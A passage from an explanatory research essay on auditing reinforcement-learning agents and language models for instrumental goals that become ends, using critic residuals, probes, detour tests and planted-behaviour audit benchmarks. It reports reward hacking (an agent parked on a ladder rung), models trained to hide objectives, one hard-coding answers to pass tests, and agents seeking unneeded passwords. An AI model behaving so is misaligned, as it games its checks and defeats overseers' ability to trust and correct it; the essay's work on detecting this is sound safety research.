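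Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and then transferred the weights that had changed most back to the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy. The researcher took this as evidence that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, and saw no sign that it plans towards them over the long term. If so, looking for an internal goal called "wood" may be a mistake, and it is more useful to test whether the agent still gathers wood by reflex when wood is useless.

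### Preferences that outlast their training

Brown and Young's maze agents show that a policy's choices can be orderly even far from its training. The researchers trained 12 agents to reach one kind of object each, then retrained copies to reach a second kind, producing 96 more agents. Across these 108 agents and 276 pairs of objects, a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in held-out pairs 89.73% of the time.

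Brown and Young call such preferences coherent. The probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. A difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. These 108 agents never had to choose between two objects during training, so nothing had forced their choices to fit a single ranking.

Values from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. An agent that had learned to reach one object continued to favour that object's colour and shape after learning to reach another, even if the two objects had nothing in common. A version of Brown and Young's model that used only the last stage predicted the agents' preferences less well than the full model.

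Their model offers a simple explanation. Suppose training stops changing an agent's values once its goal object has a total value of 10. After learning to reach red crosses, the agent values "red" and "cross" at 5 each. Learning to reach black rings then raises "black" and "ring" to 5 each. "Red" and "cross" stay at 5 because the second stage contains no red objects or crosses, so training never corrects those values. The experiment therefore shows only that old values can last when later training doesn't correct them, not that they resist correction.

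Brown and Young recorded choices but not critics' estimates. Their setup could still answer this section's question directly if one placed each agent next to each object, read off the critic's estimate, and checked how often the higher estimate matched the object the agent prefers. The scores fitted to behaviour set a standard of about 90%. If the critic's estimates did hardly better than chance, they would be of little use for predicting what the policy pursues.

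Alignment researchers disagree about whether more capable agents would keep such proxies. In the discussion of Turner's essay, Paul Christiano argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to be rewarded will outperform trying to complete the task, so he expects training to favour the reward-seeking policy over time. Steve Byrnes replied that the agent might come to want task completion first, and might never explore the situations where seeking reward works better. Experiments on small maze agents can't settle this, because those agents lack the understanding that both arguments assume.

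### How much of a critic does a language model have?

When developers train a language model with PPO, the model is the policy. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. A reward model or an automatic checker scores the finished response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the critic is often an extra output attached to the language model, and that it predicts this score along with any penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. *TPPO* (2026) shows that if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the critic estimates the chance that the current policy will finish the response correctly.

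An auditor could use such a critic to make a cut-route comparison. For example, if a model working as an agent on a computer has just obtained an administrator's password, the auditor could compare the critic's estimates with and without the password, once for a task that requires it and once for a task that doesn't.

Often, though, there is no critic to examine. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that PPO-style methods have fallen out of favour for language models because an accurate critic is hard and expensive to train. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) estimates that PPO's critic roughly doubles the cost of training, and describes GRPO (group relative policy optimization) and its variants as among the most widely used alternatives.

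GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and compares the scores. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. No network estimates the value of an unfinished answer, so an auditor has no value estimate to attribute. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point in defence of PPO, although its own critic is part of a small controller that steers a language model, not part of the language model's training.

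A means can still become an end when training drops the critic. If most successful answers involve obtaining a password, GRPO strengthens that step along with the rest of the answer. The model could then learn to obtain passwords even for tasks that don't need them, and the auditor would have to detect this from the model's behaviour.

#### The return of the critic

Several research groups revived critics in 2026, mainly to work out which steps in a long task deserve credit. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter agent to work in the command line, using a separate critic of the same size. Training raised the share of tasks it solved on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark from 49.4% to 64.0%. Shan and colleagues built a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. *Start Classifying* treats the critic's prediction as a choice among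 categories.

A critic's mistakes may matter less in these systems than in games. Yang and colleagues set both γ and λ to 1, the setting where the useless key had an advantage of 0. The critic then serves only as a *baseline*, an estimate that training subtracts from the final score. Choi and colleagues show that a baseline doesn't change the average update if it is independent of the response being scored, and the same argument covers a critic that sees only the text before each token. A bad baseline of this kind makes training noisier but doesn't change what training favours on average. Shan and colleagues say more generally that value estimates leave the objective unchanged in expectation, but this isn't guaranteed for an inaccurate critic when λ is below 1.

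Results from Yang and colleagues also suggest that a better critic doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. They measured *explained variance*, which is 1 for a perfect critic and negative for one that does worse than a constant guess. In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the critic's learning rate improved explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the agent's reward stayed flat. Since 0.11 is still poor, a good critic might still have made a difference.

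An auditor would have to check how reliable such a critic is. Shan and colleagues trained conventional critics with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters to estimate one fixed model's success. Larger critics were hardly more accurate, and at every size the error varied sharply between random seeds. A residual found in one critic might therefore not appear in another trained the same way with a different seed.

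In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the critic's estimate rose when the model confirmed a conclusion but did not fall when the model made the mistake that later led to a contradiction. The paper attributes this to the critic being trained to predict whether the final answer will be correct, rather than whether the current step is. That can't be the whole explanation. Unless the model usually recovers from such mistakes, they also make a correct final answer less likely, so the critic's estimate should have fallen. The evidence is preliminary and rests on a few examples, but the fault resembles that of a critic whose estimate doesn't fall when the chest is missing.

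### Expected reward inside a language model

A language model's activations may contain an estimate of its own success, even without a separate critic. Choi and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict a model's average score on a question from the model's hidden activations and its uncertainty about each token. They tested four models with up to 120 billion parameters on tasks including mathematics, coding and tool use. The probe was about as accurate as a separately trained critic the same size as the model, and often more accurate. However, the probe had an advantage because its input included activations from a complete response, while the critic's input was only the question.

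Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for the individual neurons that carry this information. They found that less than 1% of the neurons in a layer were enough to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and called them value neurons. Another small group tracked TD errors. Their activity rose when the model made unexpected progress and fell when it made a mistake.

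They then switched off the top 1% of value neurons in one layer at a time. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers, while switching off randomly chosen neurons left it at 74.6%. In a separate test on one layer, the model's recall of facts hardly changed.

Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Some of the neurons may have unusually large activations, in which case removing them would disrupt the model whatever they represent. The result also doesn't show that the model chooses its words by expected reward, just as a student's ability to tell that an exam is going badly doesn't show what the student wants.

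For an audit of instrumental values, these probes have much the same limits as a critic. They are trained to predict success on particular kinds of task and may generalize badly, so if a probe gave a high value to an unneeded password, the error could be in the probe rather than the language model. However, auditors can train probes on models that never had a critic, and can choose training tasks in which passwords are sometimes useless.

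A value estimate predicts behaviour better when the finished system uses it to choose actions. Xu and colleagues also used the neurons that track TD errors to guide a search through possible reasoning steps while the model was answering. If such a system overvalued obtaining a password, the search would favour steps that obtained one, even if the language model would rarely take them on its own.

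## How would such an audit be run, and how does it compare with other safeguards?

To audit a game agent, an auditor needs a saved copy of its critic, its frozen policy, and a simulator that can run edited levels. The auditor starts with a long list of things the agent might value for their own sake and ends with a few behavioural tests. The early steps take little effort but are error-prone, so they are mainly useful for deciding where to focus the later ones.

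### Drawing up the list and shortening it

The list should include everything that regularly preceded reward in training. Some entries will be resources, such as keys, tools or health. Others will be proxies that happened to be near the reward, such as the wall behind the coin in CoinRun. The auditor can find entries by counting which objects and places appear in the last moves before each reward in recorded training episodes. The list can easily reach a hundred entries once it includes colours and corners of the screen.

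Attribution can shorten the list of candidates if the auditor applies it to the right states. Once the auditor removes every chest from a maze, none of the candidates can lead to reward. Integrated gradients can then divide any remaining value among the objects in view. Objects with a share near 0 move to the bottom of the list, but those with large negative shares should stay near the top because they may be cancelling a positive share. Objects that always appear together should stay on the list together until an edit separates them.

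The best evidence that attribution can narrow down candidates comes from language models. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 copies of a small model to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. Each rule used between one and four of ten labelled fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. An automated auditor saw ten answers and had to predict the others. For models not trained to explain themselves, the auditor predicted 75.0% correctly from the answers alone, 77.9% with gradient attributions added, and 79.7% with a related method called relevance patching. Other tools for reading a network's internals gave no reliable improvement.

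Attribution helped more with naming the fields that mattered. Relevance patching raised the auditor's score from 61.6% to 78.4% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly named fields. For rules with four fields, the score rose from 34.0% to 56.7%, but the auditor still predicted only about 61% of answers correctly, when guessing would get about half. So the method was much better at finding the relevant fields than at showing how the model combined them. That is enough for a shortlist, but the test used rules planted in a language model, and nobody seems to have run it on a critic.

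### Testing what remains

For each shortlisted candidate, the auditor builds levels in which the candidate can no longer lead to reward, makes the cut-route comparison, and subtracts the residual of a retrained reference critic to allow for option value. The auditor can use objects that never affected reward, such as torches, to set the threshold for an alarm. If one in ten of these objects exceeds the threshold, about one in ten candidates that have not become intrinsically valued probably will too.

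The last step is the detour test, which measures how much reward the policy gives up to get the candidate. The policy and the critic can learn different proxies, so all four combinations of results are possible.

| Excess residual? | Costly detour? | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent gives up reward for something useless, and its critic overrates that thing. It may want the thing or wrongly expect it to pay. |
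| Yes | No | The critic is wrong, but the frozen policy doesn't act on the error in these levels. Further training, or a search guided by the critic, could change that. |
| No | Yes | The policy has a habit that the critic's present estimates don't explain. |
| No | No | The auditor has found no sign of a problem with this candidate in these kinds of level. |

An auditor who runs the detour test only after an alarm will miss the cases in the third row, so the test is also worth running on a random sample of unflagged candidates. Such a habit may be fairly easy to remove if training resumes in those levels, because a critic that correctly rates the useless key at 0 will give the policy accurate feedback.

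A clean result rules out only the candidates the auditor tested. An agent that had learned to seek anything bright in the green colour channel would pass every test for keys, chests and corners. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a similar limitation in language models. Its method retrains a small share of a model's weights on examples of a suspected behaviour, on the assumption that the model will learn its own hidden behaviour fastest. This worked for four of five toy models, but only when the examples matched the hidden behaviour. Even with matching examples, the method missed the fifth model's planted tendency to leave tasks unfinished.

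### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose that 5 of 100 candidates are intrinsic values, and that the test catches 4 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 95, which is 9 or 10. The auditor gets 13 or 14 flagged candidates, and under a third of them are intrinsic. The test is still informative, because a flagged candidate's chance of being intrinsic rises from 5% to about 30%, and an unflagged candidate's falls to about 1%.

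Nobody knows what proportion of such candidates are intrinsic values, and the result depends heavily on it. The table gives expected numbers for the same test at different assumed proportions.

| Situation | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 real among 100 | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| 1 real among 100 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 7% |
| Attribution first cuts the list to 40 and keeps all 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 53% |
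| Attribution first cuts the list to 40 but loses 1 of the 5 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 47% |
| A detour test with the same error rates follows the first row's alarms | 3.2 | 0.95 | 77% |

Shortening the list helps because it removes candidates that could have caused false alarms. A second test helps even more, but the auditor then finds about three of the five real values instead of four. The 77% is also correct only if the two tests' errors are independent. A strange-looking level may cause errors in both the critic and the policy, especially if they share part of a network. The second test would then be weaker confirmation than the 77% implies.

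### How large a residual should worry anyone?

A residual larger than the noise may still be too small to change what the agent does. Suppose an agent chooses its moves by the critic's estimates, and the critic adds 0.3 for a spare key even when a chest is available. If the chest is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, waiting one extra step for the chest reduces its value by much more than 0.3, so the agent will leave the key alone. With a discount factor of 0.999, the reduction is only about 0.01 per step, so the agent would take a detour of up to about 30 steps to get the key.

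That loss is limited because the agent gets the 0.3 only once. A means that keeps paying is more dangerous, as in the three-state world of Marklund and colleagues, where a small reward for the means keeps the agent there for ever. How small it can be depends on how long the agent takes to leave the common state. If that takes n steps on average, the end pays M, and the flawed reward function pays b at the means, a full round trip takes n + 2 steps and earns b + M. Staying at the means earns b on every step, so it is better if

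b > (b + M)/(n + 2), or equivalently b > M/(n + 1).

When n is 100, the best policy for the flawed reward stays at the means forever once b exceeds M/101. The example's reward of M/20 is about five times that threshold. When n is 1,000, a reward of a thousandth of M is enough. So no fixed percentage of the end's value is a safe limit on the reward for a means.

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable: it has a highly rewarding state that the agent can't visit often, and another state with high value but low reward that the agent can visit as often as it likes. The maze with one chest can have both. Opening the chest gives a reward of 10 and ends the game, while the agent can hold the key indefinitely. If a flawed reward function gave a reward of b for every move on which the agent kept the key, keeping it forever would be worth b/(1 − γ), where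 γ is the discount factor. That exceeds 10 when b is above 1 for γ = 0.9, or above 0.01 for γ = 0.999.

Marklund and colleagues describe a similar case that really happened. In 2018, Ibarz and others trained an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge, using a reward function learned from human feedback. The agent had to cross a ladder to get a key and finish the level. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, apparently because people expected progress from there, so the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

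#### When would a critic's error be optimized like this?

The theorem concerns a policy optimized from scratch, and fully, for the flawed reward. A residual in a PPO critic isn't a reward, and continued training normally reduces it, so the agent on the ladder is a poor model of the effect of an ordinary residual.

It becomes a much better model if a developer uses the critic's output to reward a new agent. If the new agent receives V(s) on every step, holding the useless key earns it 6 per step, for a discounted total of 60 when the discount factor is 0.9. It would be safer to add the change, γV(s′) − V(s), to the game's own reward. This is potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged however wrong V is. Marklund and colleagues mention a related result by Knox and others, that using the exact optimal advantage as the reward also preserves the best policies. In those experiments,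 however, agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

A system that searches for states to which a frozen critic assigns a high value can also get stuck at a useless key, because no further training corrects the estimate. In either case, the auditor should pay attention to even a small residual. For a frozen policy that doesn't consult the critic, the auditor should give the detour test more weight than the residual.

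### Training on levels that separate means from ends

An auditor who can build a maze with a useless key can usually also train the agent on it. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents were far more likely to go for the coin when 2% of training levels had it in a random place, and that more such levels helped further. Training of this kind is a strong alternative to any audit, since it fixes the fault as well as revealing it.

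The 2% figure does not hold in every environment. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed a maze's goal at random within a region in the top right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training needed the proxy and the true goal to differ in about 10% of levels in two of their three games, including Keys and Chests, and in about 1% in the third. The designer must also know what to vary, and the reward must be correct in the new levels.

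Minimax-regret training reduces the need to know in advance which levels will expose a problem. *Regret* is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the policy gets there. An adversary looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them. A policy that collects useless keys has high regret in mazes where doing so lowers its return, so the adversary should choose those mazes increasingly often.

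Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that minimizing worst-case regret works in the ideal case. Their policy observes which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every level and the minimum worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore loses at most ε on any mix of levels, whatever proxy it might have learned. Ordinary training has no such guarantee, because it can leave a large loss on a rare level.

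In practice, the adversary has to find the right levels and estimate the regret. The strongest version in the experiments made new levels by editing existing ones and calculated the best possible return exactly. It prevented misgeneralization in all three games at every nonzero proportion of separating levels that the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000. When there were no separating levels to begin with, it could still succeed if its edits could create some.

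A more realistic version estimated the best possible return on each level from the highest return the agent had ever achieved there. In Keys and Chests, it did worse than ordinary training. High returns are hard to achieve by chance in mazes with few chests, so the estimate probably missed much of the regret in those mazes. Unfortunately, Keys and Chests is the only one of the three games in which a resource is a means to an end.

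An audit of the critic could help if future regret estimates use a value network's predictions, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest they might. If the predictions stand in for the policy's own return and the network overvalues useless keys, then in mazes with few chests the policy will seem to do better than it does. The adversary would then avoid these mazes, although training on them could correct the policy. Checking the network's residual for keys before using its predictions this way would reveal the risk.

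If the designer trains on separating levels, the auditor should hold back some kinds, such as mazes with a chest behind a wall, to check that the agent hasn't only learned an exception.

### Policies that a person can read

Another way to find a misplaced goal is to make the policy simple enough to inspect. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, trains a policy as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no checks that ends in an action. Earlier methods often trained a neural network first and then converted it to a tree, which could behave quite differently from the network. Marton trains the tree directly with PPO, so a person can inspect the same policy that chooses the actions.

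Marton's case study used a small grid game with the goal always in the top right corner and the lava in a fixed place. The agent solved it every time, but the tree showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and not step into lava. The tree had no check that would lead the agent around lava or towards the goal from elsewhere. When Marton moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as one would expect from the tree. After he retrained it with random positions, the agent solved the altered levels, and the new tree included checks for the goal.

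Reading a tree has a clear advantage over attribution when keys are useless. If the branch that sends the agent to a key never checks for a chest, the auditor can see the fault without already suspecting keys. However, the tree describes only the policy. Marton kept a neural network as the critic, and found that giving the critic the same architecture as the policy hurt performance.

The method has limits. Trees averaged about 50 nodes on five control tasks, which is small enough to read, but on the hardest task, landing a spacecraft, the tree scored −57, compared with 241 for an ordinary network. The agent in the case study's game had a simple three-by-three view, and a tree over thousands of raw pixels would be much harder to interpret. The game's designers had also built it to test for misgeneralization, so we can't infer from this example how often a reader would notice an unexpected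 fault.

### Audits with a known answer

Researchers have tested audits of language models by planting an objective and asking auditors to find it. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a hidden objective that involved exploiting errors in the reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. An automated investigator made ten guesses per attempt. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue.

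Tools that read the models' internals did less well. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it on those with the strongest training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that investigators sometimes had relevant evidence and still missed the behaviour. In one case, internal features pointed to the format of programming competitions, but the investigators asked generic coding questions and didn't discover that the model was writing fixed answers to pass tests. Thinking of the right hypothesis was harder than checking it, and that difficulty is also the main weakness of an audit that starts from a list of candidates.

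Much of this success depends on the models being able to write. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in models for clinical tasks. Auditors without access to the models' internals did better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. A maze agent writes nothing, so its auditor can't use this kind of evidence.

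Results with planted behaviours also may not carry over to natural ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the training method greatly affected how easily tools could detect the same planted behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, a model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

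Another model then tried to predict whether such edits would change the target's behaviour. Three tools for reading internal activations, all of which had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours, did not improve its predictions. The tools usually detected both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. Attribution wasn't among the methods tested, but the finding still supports using edits as the deciding test. A full investigation using edits cost only about $1–2.

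A developer could test a critic audit on agents whose values are already known. For example, it could train a dozen agents on Keys and Chests, secretly giving half of them a small reward for each step they hold a key, and then ask an auditor to identify that half using only the critics. The measured rates would replace the assumed 80% and 10% in the base-rate example. They would probably be too optimistic, because training would reinforce a planted value directly, whereas a natural residual depends on how the network happens to generalize.

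### What attribution on a critic can add

The clearest advantage of critic attribution is that it takes less computation than detour runs. Testing 40 candidates in 50 mazes each, with four critic outputs per maze, takes 8,000 evaluations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues evaluated their agents over 512 steps per level, so this is about as much computation as 16 runs of that length. One detour run per candidate and maze would take 2,000 runs, or about a million steps. The auditor needs the reference critic, which takes more computation, only for candidates flagged in the first readings.

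The first readings also need no *rollouts*, meaning runs in which the agent acts, because the auditor can read the critic's estimate for a state directly, provided the developer trained a critic and kept it. Avoiding rollouts saves little time in a fast maze simulator, where a million steps take only minutes. It matters more when each run ties up a robot or takes a language-model agent hours, or when letting the agent pursue a suspicious resource could do harm.

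Attribution can also suggest a behavioural test that the auditor wouldn't have thought of. In one set of runs by Sheshadri and colleagues, the investigator found a model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts without extra tools. When it could see the model's active internal features, some of which concerned AI governance, it asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16. Two tools that only prompted the model did better, at 15 of 16. Likewise, an auditor who can easily run the detour test on every candidate should do that first, then use attribution to look for candidates missing from the list.
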